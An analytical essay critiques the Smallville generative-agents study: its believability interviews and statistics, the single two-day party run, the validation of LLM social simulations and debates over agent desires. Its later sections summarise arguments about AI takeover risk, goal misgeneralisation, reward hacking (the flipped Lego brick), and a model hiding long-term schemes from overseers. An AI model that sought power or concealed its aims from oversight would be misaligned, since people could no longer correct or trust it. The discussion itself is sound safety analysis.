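Park and colleagues report an effect size of d = 8.16, or "eight standard deviations", for the full design compared with the bare model. Cohen's d is normally the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individuals within the groups. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, and a value of 8 would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped.

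But here the researchers divided by TrueSkill's σ, which Microsoft, whose researchers developed TrueSkill, describes as the uncertainty in the system's estimate of a player's skill. It starts large and shrinks as results come in. If only ten people had ranked the answers, σ would have been larger and d smaller, even with equally believable answers. A d calculated this way mainly shows that the researchers had collected enough rankings to be confident about the order.

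The arithmetic is also hard to reproduce. The two ratings differ by 8.68, and the usual pooled σ is 0.71, which makes d about 12. The paper doesn't show how the researchers got 8.16. It is more useful to divide the gap by β, the assumed variation from game to game, which gives about 2.1. That fits the 93% win rate. The difference is large, but some raters would still rank the two conditions the other way around.

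To check that the order wasn't due to chance, Park and colleagues applied the Kruskal-Wallis test to the raw ranks and obtained H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001. This test assumes that the groups are independent, but every rater ranked all five sources, so putting one source first pushed the others down. The Friedman test is designed for such data. If each rater gave a complete ranking without ties, the published H corresponds to a Friedman statistic of about 120. Chance alone would produce a value above 18.5 only once in a thousand experiments, so the overall result still holds.

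Smaller differences need more caution. Pairwise follow-up tests found every difference significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the bare model. This is odd because their ratings are 1.74 apart, while the two partial ablations are only 1.24 apart and did differ significantly. The two methods can disagree because the tests used the raw ranks, whereas TrueSkill processes one ranking after another. The paper doesn't discuss the mismatch.

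The human crowdworkers had seen the replay and could look things up, yet their answers were rated no better than those of a model with no memory. The crowdworkers may have made little effort, or raters may have found fluent, detailed answers more believable. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the second would be a problem with the measure itself.

### Good answers and false details

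Park also read the answers to see how they differed. Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing Rajiv Patel, a painter she had met, when she had no access to observations, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she did. Maria had talked to Wolfgang many times, but she didn't know what he might like for his birthday until she had access to reflections, when she suggested books or software about mathematical music composition. These examples are good evidence that the components helped the model answer questions about a character's past.

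Agents with the full design also made mistakes, some of them quite believable. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. Yuriko's error is easy to spot. Isabella's is a false statement about Sam's intentions, and a rater could believe it unless they searched her memory stream. A character's account of its own intentions could be wrong in the same way.

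### What an interview can reveal about a purpose

The researchers ran only the full design in the town for the two days. Each ablated version then answered from whatever part of the resulting record they left accessible, so the version without plans could still draw on memories of things Klaus had done because of a plan.

The researchers had a sensible reason for using the same record of events for every version of the characters. If they had rerun the town for each version, the characters would have met different people and had different conversations, leaving no common events to ask about. The researchers argue that the shared record probably made the ablated versions look better than they were, since a character without plans would have had a less coherent life to remember. That seems likely. But because the record was shared, the experiment measured how plans affected the characters'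 answers afterward, not whether plans made the two days themselves more consistent.

The five plan questions in the paper's appendix are all about the current day, although Park and colleagues introduce them as a way to probe long-term plans and give the example "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" Three are about what the character will be doing at six in the morning, six in the evening and ten at night, and two are about what it will have just finished at noon and at one o'clock. Since the interviews came at the end of the run, several of those hours may already have passed, depending on the time of day in the simulation when the researchers stopped it.

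Klaus answers these questions fluently. He says he will be working on his research paper in the library at six in the evening, and at ten he will probably be studying, because he needs to keep up with the research and writing. He also expects to get out of bed at six in the morning, although he said in the self-knowledge questions that his weekday starts at seven. That inconsistency is trivial, and a person might make it too. The bigger problem is that the experiment never compared these answers with where Klaus actually went.

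The interviews give some indirect support for carry-over, the first of the four tests for sustained purpose. At the end of two days, the software could still find things that a character had learned earlier, and a goal can guide a character only if it stays in the record. But the interviewer's question served as the retrieval query, so asking Klaus about six o'clock could bring up his plan for the evening. In the town, an afternoon might pass without anyone mentioning his paper, and he could fail to work on it even if he would have remembered it when asked.

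An interview answer about the party can't establish that Isabella's intention to hold it steered her actions, because the interviews didn't compare actions. The researchers could have started the town twice from the same point, with and without that intention, and compared how she spent her time. As they feared, a single pair of runs would diverge for accidental reasons, so they would have needed to average many pairs. One run cost thousands of dollars, so it's understandable that they didn't try.

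The reaction questions come closest to measuring resilience. The characters had to say how they would respond to situations such as an occupied bathroom, an empty refrigerator and a fire in the street. The researchers considered these questions a baseline for believable behaviour. Klaus said that if he saw a friend, he would greet him but explain that he was on his way to the library and didn't have much time. He put his research ahead of a distraction in his answer, but the interview didn't test whether he would do so if a friend actually kept talking to him.

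The listed questions reveal almost nothing about closure. The researchers didn't ask any agent whether a goal was complete or whether it was time to give one up. They did ask whether there was a Valentine's Day party, and Klaus correctly answered that Isabella organised one, but the question's past tense already implied that any party was over.

Park and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the timescale as short and the human baseline as limited, and call for longer observation, tougher benchmarks and comparisons between different language models. They also warn that the agents' robustness is largely unknown. For example, someone might convince a character that it remembers an event that never happened. Because the character's goals are stored in the same memory, the same method could give it a new goal or talk it out of an old one.

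### The dispute over believability

The choice of measure mattered beyond one paper once other researchers began building simulated towns and societies. Many of them wanted to study real societies, which brought them into the older field of agent-based modelling. Researchers in this field simulate many individuals, each following simple rules, and study the patterns that result. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Critics had complained for decades that such models reflected the modeller's assumptions more than any data, and language models offered simulated individuals who at least talked like people.

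Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers on such simulations, including Smallville's. They found that 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment and that 15 of those used nothing else. They counted as subjective assessment both believability ratings and arguments, made without a numerical comparison, that a simulation resembled a well-known social pattern. Fourteen of the 35 papers used judgements by experts, crowdworkers or language models.

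Their standard is operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to find out how a new ranking algorithm would affect arguments between users. To support their conclusions, they need to show that the simulated users share posts and respond to one another as real users do. Showing that the simulated posts read like real ones does little to support them. Similarly, anyone who wants to know whether Isabella's intention to throw a party guides her for two days needs to check what she does in that time rather than the style of her answers.

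Larooij and Törnberg also distrust the judges, because untrained people are poor at telling machine-written text from human text. They note that statistical comparisons tend to find differences that readers miss, with language models writing longer, more polite and more articulate replies than people do. This makes it more plausible that fluency helped the full design beat the crowdworkers, though nobody has tested that on the Smallville answers. In the first version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they add that most of these studies drew on a single run, which they compare to drawing conclusions from one case study. The Smallville interviews share this weakness, since all hundred raters judged characters from one simulation.

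Li and Tao (2026) make a sharper version of the complaint in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. They argue that a character can produce a convincing transcript while the process behind its decisions is wrong, and that interview ratings may mostly measure how plausible its story is. Training a model on more narrative text might improve how a character describes its motives without making it act on them when the incentives change, so the character could still fail the test of steering.

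Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, explain the gap with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because sliding one along the other adds the logarithms. The sticks give the right answers, but they don't explain how most people multiply, because most people don't use that method. Likewise, a simulation that produces a realistic social pattern shows one way the pattern could arise, not necessarily how it does. Zhao and colleagues argue that believability ratings assess whether a simulation can produce the right output. To explain the real process, or to predict what a new policy would do, researchers also need evidence that the simulation works the way the real process does.

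This standard is stricter than the question about purpose requires. An agent that kept a goal for months by a method no human uses, such as rereading a text file every morning, would still have kept it. But the argument's point that one output can have several causes still applies. Klaus might mention his research because the software retrieved yesterday's plan, because the subject is in his character summary, or because a language model is likely to make any sociology student talk about research. The researchers could inspect the prompts to see which sentences were there, but to learn which ones mattered, they would have to remove some and run the model again.

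### Measuring days instead of answers

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried comparing simulated days with real ones in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They put 11 cameras in a shared office for a working week and recorded 43 hours of video. Of the 55 people who appeared, five were there often enough to simulate. The researchers labelled what these five were doing at each moment, using six categories such as working at a computer, talking and having a meal. They then built a virtual copy of the office and used agents whose design drew on Smallville's to simulate the five over an eight-hour day.

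The researchers tried six ways of making the agents resemble the real people. In one, the office workers wrote their own character descriptions. In others, the agents received examples of complete real days, or statistics on which activity tends to follow which and at what time. The statistics brought the overall mix and order of activities closest to reality, but they also split the day into too many short pieces and made each person's days too similar to one another. The various kinds of character description made little difference by comparison. A simulation could match the group as a whole while getting the individuals wrong.

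An agent that works, eats and chats in a sensible order would look believable to most viewers, and few would notice that it switched activities too often. Comparing the agent with the camera record exposes that error. Matching real activity still isn't evidence of purpose, because the label "working at a computer" applies whether someone is finishing a report due on Friday or has forgotten about it. The office study is a better test of whether simulated people behave like real ones, but it adds little evidence about whether they pursue goals.

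There is still no agreed method for validating simulations that use language-model agents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), a paper that uses such a simulation, describes the ways of validating them as "nascent" and lists the Smallville interviews among the existing approaches.

### Where believability is enough

The critics accept that believability has some use. Larooij and Törnberg consider subjective judgement a useful first check on whether a simulation is plausible, and Zhao and colleagues accept the ability to produce the right output as a fair standard for exploratory or illustrative work. Believability is arguably the right standard for a game. A player who meets Isabella in a café wants her to remember yesterday's conversation and react sensibly to a fire, and how the software produces that behaviour doesn't matter as long as the player finds her convincing.

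Park and colleagues made a similar case for prototypes, such as the simulated online communities of *Social Simulacra*. A simulation can show a designer a problem even if it doesn't predict how often the problem will occur. In their discussion of risks, they wrote that generative agents should never replace real people in studies and design, and should be used for early ideas or for theories that would be dangerous to test on people.

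This is a good defence of the paper's main claim that the characters were believable and that memory, planning and reflection made them more so. It works less well for the paper's references to long-term coherence. The appendix describes the plan questions as testing the ability to "generate and maintain consistent long-term and short-term plans", but maintaining a plan takes time and each interview took place at a single moment.

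### Copies of 1,052 real people

Researchers could test little beyond the believability of Smallville's characters, because they were fictional and there was no real Klaus to compare with the simulated one. Park and several of his co-authors next simulated real people, whose answers could be checked. They published the first version of the work in 2024 and have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from the AI company Anthropic. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they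 repeated the survey questions, test and games so that the researchers could see how consistent each person was.

To simulate a participant, the software put information about that person in the prompt and told the model to answer as they would. On the survey, simulations based on interviews were 69.4% accurate, and adding the person's other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. Simulations given only facts such as age, race and political leaning were 60.4% accurate. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

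The researchers also tried participants' short self-descriptions, the nearest thing in the study to Smallville's seed paragraphs. These scored 59.7%, while picking the most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3%. A paragraph may be enough to create a character that viewers find convincing, but here it barely improved predictions of a particular person's opinions.

People often quote an accuracy of 85% from the first version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of individual personalities, explains that this figure is relative to people's own consistency, so a simulation that agreed with participants as often as they agreed with themselves would score 100%. By the same method, the newer interview result would be about 87%, and always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%. The paper also notes that the study measured recorded answers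 and tasks and did not follow anyone over a longer period.

The games came closest to measuring what people do. Participants decided, for example, how much money to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.28 for assuming that everybody made the average choice. Participants' own choices shifted by only 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was something stable to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how that affects their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If two hours of a real person's self-description don't help a model predict what that person does, a few sentences from Klaus about his evening are weak evidence of what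 he would do.

Time matters much less in the new simulations than in the old ones. A simulated survey participant receives the same background information for each question and doesn't live through a series of days, so it never has to maintain a goal. In exchange, the researchers gained an objective measure.

Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, all from the Smallville team, are among the founders of Simile, which came out of secrecy in February 2026 with $100 million in funding. According to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026), the pharmacy company CVS Health uses Simile for simulated focus groups and the polling company Gallup uses it for digital panels. Park, the chief executive, has said that Simile can predict about 80% of the questions analysts ask on companies' earnings calls. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’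 of real consumers* that the company raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. Dina describes the product as AI twins that companies survey instead of running real market research, which is hard to reconcile with the advice Park and his colleagues gave in 2023.

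## The two-day run of 2023: a party, an election and the agents who did not come

The interviews tested what the characters could say about their lives. For a second evaluation, Park and colleagues looked at what all 25 characters did over two full game days. They measured how far two pieces of news spread, how many pairs of characters got to know each other, and how many guests came to Isabella's party. They call such results emergent, meaning that they came from the characters' interactions and were not programmed. This evaluation is the paper's best evidence about purpose, because a guest who arrives at five o'clock has acted on the invitation as well as talked about it.

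### From one intention to a party

The researchers gave Isabella the intention to throw a party, with its time and place, and wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. They say they set up nothing else in this story, though all the characters started with occupations and relationships, and Isabella's job brought potential guests to her. Nobody told the characters to spread the news, decorate the café or bring a date.

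Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, at the café and elsewhere. She spent the afternoon of February 13 decorating the café. Maria, a close friend and regular customer, came in and agreed to help when Isabella asked. That night Maria invited Klaus, who gladly accepted. At 5 p.m. the next day, five guests, including Maria and Klaus, arrived at the café.

Klaus going to the party is more surprising than Isabella inviting people to it. Isabella started with an intention to hold a party, which more or less includes inviting people, so her invitations are close to following an instruction. Klaus's initial memories didn't include a party, so he had to hear about it in a conversation, and something about that conversation had to affect where he went the next day.

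### Twelve invitations and five guests

At the end of the run, the researchers asked every character whether they knew about the party. Thirteen said yes, including Isabella. For each yes, the researchers searched the character's memory stream for the conversation in which the news had come up and found one every time.

| Stage | Characters |
|---|---|
| Living in the town | 25 |
| Knew about the party | 13 |
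| Invited, which leaves out Isabella | 12 |
| Invited and named no conflict | 9 |
| Came | 5 |

The researchers don't describe a similar check on the characters who said no. Some of them may have heard the news and failed to recall it, as happened in the other interviews. Rajiv, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy for mayor but said he hadn't been following the election closely, and Tom was unsure whether there was a party at all. So thirteen characters could recall the party when asked, but more may have heard about it.

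Klaus said that Isabella had invited him, but the researchers' account of the run says that Maria did. Perhaps both invited him, or perhaps the model named Isabella because she was the host.

The researchers also interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three cited conflicts. Rajiv, for example, said he was focusing on an upcoming show and had no time to make plans for Valentine's Day. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to go on the day of the party.

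Rajiv's answer could be a sign of purpose, since he put his show ahead of a party. But the paper doesn't compare his explanation with what he did during the party.

The four who liked the idea but didn't come are more informative. The invitation could easily have been missing from the two summaries used to write each day's plan, or the model may have received it and left it out of the plan. The four may also have had no interest in the party until the interviewer brought it up. The paper doesn't say which explanation is right, but in each case expressing interest was a poor guide to whether an agent would go.

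The absences don't make the agents less believable, since people often say they would love to come to something and then don't. A town where all twelve guests arrived at exactly five o'clock would probably seem less human.

### The mayoral candidate and the new acquaintances

The other piece of news was that Sam Moore was running for mayor. Only Sam knew at the start, and eight characters knew by the end. Sam told Tom in the grocery store that he wanted to make a difference in the community. Later that day, Tom discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard the news from someone else.

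The election is weaker evidence of purpose than the party. The paper reports no vote and no measure of how much Sam campaigned, so the rise from one to eight agents who knew about his candidacy shows only that the news spread.

The characters' opinions about the election are also hard to pin down. Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch with the community. Yet he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and will get a lot of support. John tells a user playing a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. The paper presents these exchanges as separate illustrations, possibly from different runs, so Tom may not have contradicted himself within a single run. Still, each reply sounds reasonable on its own, and a viewer would notice the inconsistency only by comparing them.

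To measure new relationships, the researchers asked each character about every other character, at the start and again at the end. They counted a pair as connected if each knew of the other, and calculated the density of the resulting network:

density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Here V is the number of characters and E the number of connected pairs. With 25 characters there are 300 possible pairs. The density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 connected pairs to 222, so the average character went from knowing four others to knowing almost eighteen. The researchers checked these answers too, and found that the model had hallucinated 6 of the 453.

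This is good evidence that the characters remembered whom they had met, but not that any of them set out to make friends. They kept running into each other in a small town, and the software often had them talk when they did.

### Lunch at the bar and a new taste for literature

Some behaviour became less believable as the characters learned more. Many had lunch at the café at first, but some went to a nearby bar instead once they found out about it, although the researchers had intended the bar as a place to meet later in the day. Other mistakes came from missing information about a place. A few characters entered shops that had closed at five. The dorm's only bathroom had room for one person, but some characters walked in while others were using it, probably because real dorm bathrooms usually have room for several. Park and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the descriptions of places,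 for example by calling the dorm bathroom a "one-person bathroom".

The third problem, which matters more for the simulation's purpose, was that the characters were too agreeable. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day, and ended by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. Isabella received many suggestions for her party that didn't suit her character, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, but she rarely said no. Over time she took on other characters' interests, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

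The researchers suspect instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests rather than merely continue text. It tends to make a model helpful and polite, so the model might well go along with a neighbour's suggestion as it would with a user's request, since both are text in its prompt. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by running the town on a model without the training. The memory design may also have contributed. Once Isabella had discussed a Shakespeare reading, the conversation was in her memory stream, and later reflections could treat it as evidence of what she liked.

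Klaus's interests drifted too. When an interviewer asked what inspired him most, he listed local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature, Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art. Several of these sound like his neighbours' interests, but he still related some of them to gentrification, the subject of his research paper.

This agreeableness makes the party harder to interpret. Maria agreed to help and Klaus agreed to come, but these characters seldom refuse anything, so a party was about the easiest goal Isabella could have pursued among them. If the researchers had instead given her the goal of keeping the café quiet on Valentine's Day, she would have had to turn down the networking event, and her agreeableness would have made that harder.

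### What Isabella and Klaus kept overnight

Isabella's goal carried over from one day to the next without a reminder from a user. She prepared for the party on the 13th, and it took place on the 14th. But the character summary in her prompts may have mentioned the party, which would have reminded her of it.

Klaus is arguably a better example. He accepted Maria's invitation in the evening and came the next day, so he kept a goal overnight that the researchers had never given him.

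He also provides some evidence of steering. He said in his interview that on a typical weekday he often works in the library until about six, but on February 14 he was at the café at five. (If "today" in his answer about being in the library at six meant the 14th, he was describing an evening when he had gone to a party.) Isabella's decorating also looks like steering, and her seeded intention is the obvious explanation, but a language model given the date might have a café worker put up decorations the day before Valentine's Day without that intention.

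The run did little to test resilience. Isabella's goal survived many suggestions, but those in the paper would have added to the party rather than replaced it. The paper doesn't report anyone asking her to cancel it, or any serious obstacle such as a fire at the café. There was no closure, because the run ended on the day of the party.

Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came, which is impressive given that their attendance wasn't scripted. But four of the seven who didn't come had no conflict to explain their absence.

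### One town, run once

Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days. Park and colleagues report a single run and describe no comparison town in which Isabella did not intend to hold a party. Some of the five guests might have been at the café at five o'clock for other reasons, though it is hard to believe that all five would have been.

The researchers did not run a town whose characters lacked planning or reflection, so nobody knows which components were necessary for the party. A character with only a list of observations might have held it just as well.

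Five out of twelve is very rough even as an estimate of how often invited characters turn up. If the twelve had decided independently, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 72%. But their decisions were not independent, since Maria invited Klaus. If one conversation on the evening of the 13th had gone differently, Isabella might have had two fewer guests.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, examined this problem with groups of eight agents that ran on the same model with the same instructions. The agents differed only in a short private briefing about how to divide a budget. Some groups discussed the budget for 30 rounds, while others received the briefings but never talked. Before and after, the researchers gave every agent a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets.

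Each agent's total change was the sum of how far its scores moved on the test's five traits. In one scenario, the total averaged 1.68 points for agents that had talked and 0.76 for those that hadn't. A second scenario, about a different budget, gave almost the same difference. The difference is only about 0.18 points per trait, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference was also positive on average for each of five other models, so Isabella's new taste for literature looks less like a quirk of one model. But conversation may not be the main cause. Zheng and colleagues had other agents write alone, giving them the same briefings and keeping the amount of text about the same. These agents' scores moved by 1.45 points, about three quarters of the way from the silent groups' scores to those of the talking groups, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Isabella, too,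 may have drifted partly because the model kept adding to its own account of her.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each interacting population as one observation, however many agents it contains, and compare it with a group that doesn't interact. By that standard, Smallville's 25 agents count as a single observation.

### An audit of 576 simulations

Many researchers have since reported emergent behaviour in simulated societies. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 such simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, really interact and keep a memory. Experimenters should control them as little as possible and keep them unaware of what the experiment is about. Claims of realism should be backed by a comparison with data from real people.

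Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. When the auditors gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation, the models correctly identified what it was meant to study in 65.2% of cases. They also rated 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. The 50.6% figure is less certain, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag harmless personality descriptions.

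The auditors then repeated five experiments with some of these flaws removed. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another study had reported that agents' friendships and enmities settle into patterns predicted by a well-known theory. This happened 61% of the time when the prompt listed who liked whom, but only 34% when the agents had to work it out from conversation. One of the five results, about how social networks grow, held up in the stricter test.

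Smallville was not among the five. The audit lists it as an example of an "open-ended" society, a category of ten simulations. All ten had varied profiles, interaction and memory, and models seldom guessed what the simulations were for. But most had prompts that steered the agents, and none compared its results with human data. These figures describe the category, so they don't show how Smallville scored on every point.

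The auditors' rule about control counts an instruction as a violation if the simulation could run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. Without Isabella's intention, the town would still run, but there would probably be no party. However, the audit allows for factors that are part of the research question, and Park and colleagues openly present the intention as their starting point for studying how the other characters responded. Smallville also had no counterpart to the sentence about confirmation bias, since nobody instructed Klaus to accept invitations.

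A simpler defence is that the run was only a demonstration. Park and colleagues use that word themselves, and they call their measurements of the town descriptive. One party is enough to show that a single planted intention can lead to a party without a script. *The PIMMUR Principles* supports this defence to some extent, because it exempts studies that ask only whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way, without treating the group as a model of human society.

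The defence works for the claim that such a party can happen, but it doesn't cover Park and colleagues' causal claim that the "agent architecture" initiated the invitations, the decorating and the arrivals. The language model alone might have produced some of that behaviour, given a café, a date and a guest list, and they never ran a simulation that would let them measure how much.

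## The argument since 2023 over whether such agents want anything

According to the first footnote in the Smallville paper, the agents' behaviour does "not imply genuine agency". Park and colleagues give no argument for this, and within months the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were using the same characters to argue nearly the opposite. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they describe Smallville as their main example of a "language agent", a language model combined with files of sentences that work as its beliefs, desires and plans. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they defend the stronger claim that these may be real beliefs and desires.

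### Sentences that work like desires

The argument that such agents want things starts from how stored sentences shape a Smallville character's plans, and so where the character goes. These sentences affect behaviour in roughly the way people suppose beliefs and desires do when they explain what someone did. For example, people say that Maria went to the café because she wanted to see Klaus and believed he would be there.

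The next premise is that leading theories of belief and desire require little more than this. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella invites people and decorates the café, which would tend to bring about a party. Jerry Fodor's theory requires internal states that have a meaning, cause behaviour and largely follow the generalisations of everyday psychology. An English sentence in a memory file has a meaning, and the software uses it to produce behaviour.

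Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, but they grant some exceptions. A theory that defines desire by felt pleasure would probably exclude Isabella if she isn't conscious, and a theory that requires the internal organisation of a human mind might exclude her too.

They then turn to welfare. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what she wants, so an agent with desires could have a good or bad life even without consciousness. They don't claim to have proved this, but they compare the situation to having a button that would torture a figure on a video screen. If there were a 10% chance that the figure was a real person, they argue, nobody should press the button to win ten dollars.

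Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini overstate some of what happened in Smallville. They write that the party planner met every resident and invited them all, but only twelve of the other 24 characters had an invitation. They also write that everyone in town was talking about Sam's candidacy by the end of a day, but only eight characters knew about it after two days. These mistakes make the behaviour look more thorough than it was, which matters because an argument from dispositions depends on how reliably an agent acts to bring about its goal.

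A more serious problem is with their account of how desires are stored. They suggest that to desire something is to have a sentence of the form "You desire that P" in memory, and they write that the software entered Isabella's goal into her planning module. But Park and colleagues describe no such label for desires, and the goal reached a prompt only through retrieval or one of the summaries. This doesn't refute the argument, since human desires can lie dormant too, but it means that Isabella's sentence could cause behaviour only when the software included it in a prompt.

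### Why a goal in plain English might be safer

The 2023 paper is mainly about the risk that people lose control of a very capable AI system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that goals written in plain language reduce this risk in three ways.

The older method is to train a system with a numerical reward, which can fail to capture what the designer wants. Researchers once wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A designer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and the model uses common sense to fill in what the instruction leaves out.

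Training can also produce the wrong goal even when the reward is right. One system learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. In a later game with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should take only as many as it needs.

The last advantage is that people can read the agent's goals and plans in its files, and stop it if they find something dangerous.

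To illustrate how much this might matter, they start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk. His figures, given that human-level AI is built, are 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems then encounter inputs that make them seek power, 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that the result counts as an existential catastrophe:

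0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

The risk falls from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with milder reductions. The sizes of these reductions are illustrative, so the results don't measure how much safer language agents are.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument doesn't require Isabella to want anything. They write in a footnote that it is enough for language agents to behave as though they had beliefs and desires, so someone could accept the argument and also agree with Park's footnote. The argument does require that the written goal actually drives the behaviour. One objection is that the model might have aims of its own. They reply that the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in memory,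 where people could read it. The first part of that reply fits Smallville better than current agents, whose instructions usually tell the model that it is acting as an agent.

Another critic, Yum, objected that an AI system that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answered that the paper's claim was only about humans losing control.

### The published replies

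Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, disputes the central step, arguing that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of the main theories of well-being don't imply that current systems have any. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that welfare requires consciousness, or more exactly sentience. Both welfare arguments could be right even if Isabella wants to hold a party, because an agent might have desires whose satisfaction doesn't matter morally.

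*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models is a reasonable starting point, which further evidence can overturn, but that claims about consciousness need more caution. The earlier history of believable characters is a reason not to rely too heavily on this habit. Viewers of the Woggles confidently explained why Shrimp was hitting his head, but the cause was a programming error.

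### Playing someone who wants a party

*Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) suggests that the model is playing a character and that the goals belong to the character. On this reading, Isabella wants a party in the way that Hamlet wants revenge, and there is no need to suppose that the model playing her wants one too.

"Role play with large language models" (2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate a difference between a person and a language model. A person who has thought of an object answers every question about that object. A language model may say it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

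Smallville's memory stream removes some of the model's freedom to invent details. Once the stream records that the party is at five at Hobbs Cafe, every reply that draws on that entry uses the same time and place. But the model still has to invent whatever the retrieved memories leave out, which may be why Tom dislikes Sam in one conversation and praises him in another.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar objection, that if Isabella has desires, so do the characters in a novel whose author gives them beliefs and desires and works out, step by step, what each would do. They reply that a marionette has no desires of its own because everything it does has to be explained by what the puppeteer thinks about its movements, and that the novelist's characters have none for the same reason.

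It isn't clear that Isabella passes this test. The prompt about John and Eddy in the garden includes the question of how John should react, which is much like the question a novelist asks about a character. If the model has beliefs about what John would do, John looks like a marionette. A more capable model is presumably more likely to have such beliefs, so improving the model could weaken the case that the character has desires.

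Shanahan and colleagues point out that role-play can still do harm. For example, someone can lose real money to a model playing a swindler.

### Prediction and the causal test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the important question was what helps an observer predict a system. An observer can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming it wants to win and chooses sensible moves. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, he says any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, he adds that the stance must explain the system better than physics or design does.

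If we assume Isabella wants a party, we can easily predict that she will decorate for it. Tom's interview answer is harder to explain this way, because he planned to discuss politics at a party he wasn't sure was happening. The memories the software had retrieved explain his answer much better. The intentional stance may therefore work well for some characters, or on some occasions, and badly on others.

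In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes accounts based on patterns of behaviour, like Dennett's, from those that require real internal representations. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. Smallville's agents had few such mechanisms, since Park and colleagues describe no step that checked the memory stream for contradictions.

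In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) propose a causal test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. If the cheese were on the other side, and the mouse could learn this, it would go the other way. A clock, by contrast, would strike five regardless of what effect that had.

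Two changes to Isabella's story show where these views differ. In one, the researchers delete the seed about the party before the run begins. In the other, the café closes on February 13 and Isabella finds out.

| View | No seed | Café closes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences are desires | She has no desire for a party and doesn't organise one | She still wants a party, so she looks for another place |
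| Role-play | The model plays a café worker with no party planned, who may still put up decorations | The model writes what a keen host would plausibly do, such as moving the party |
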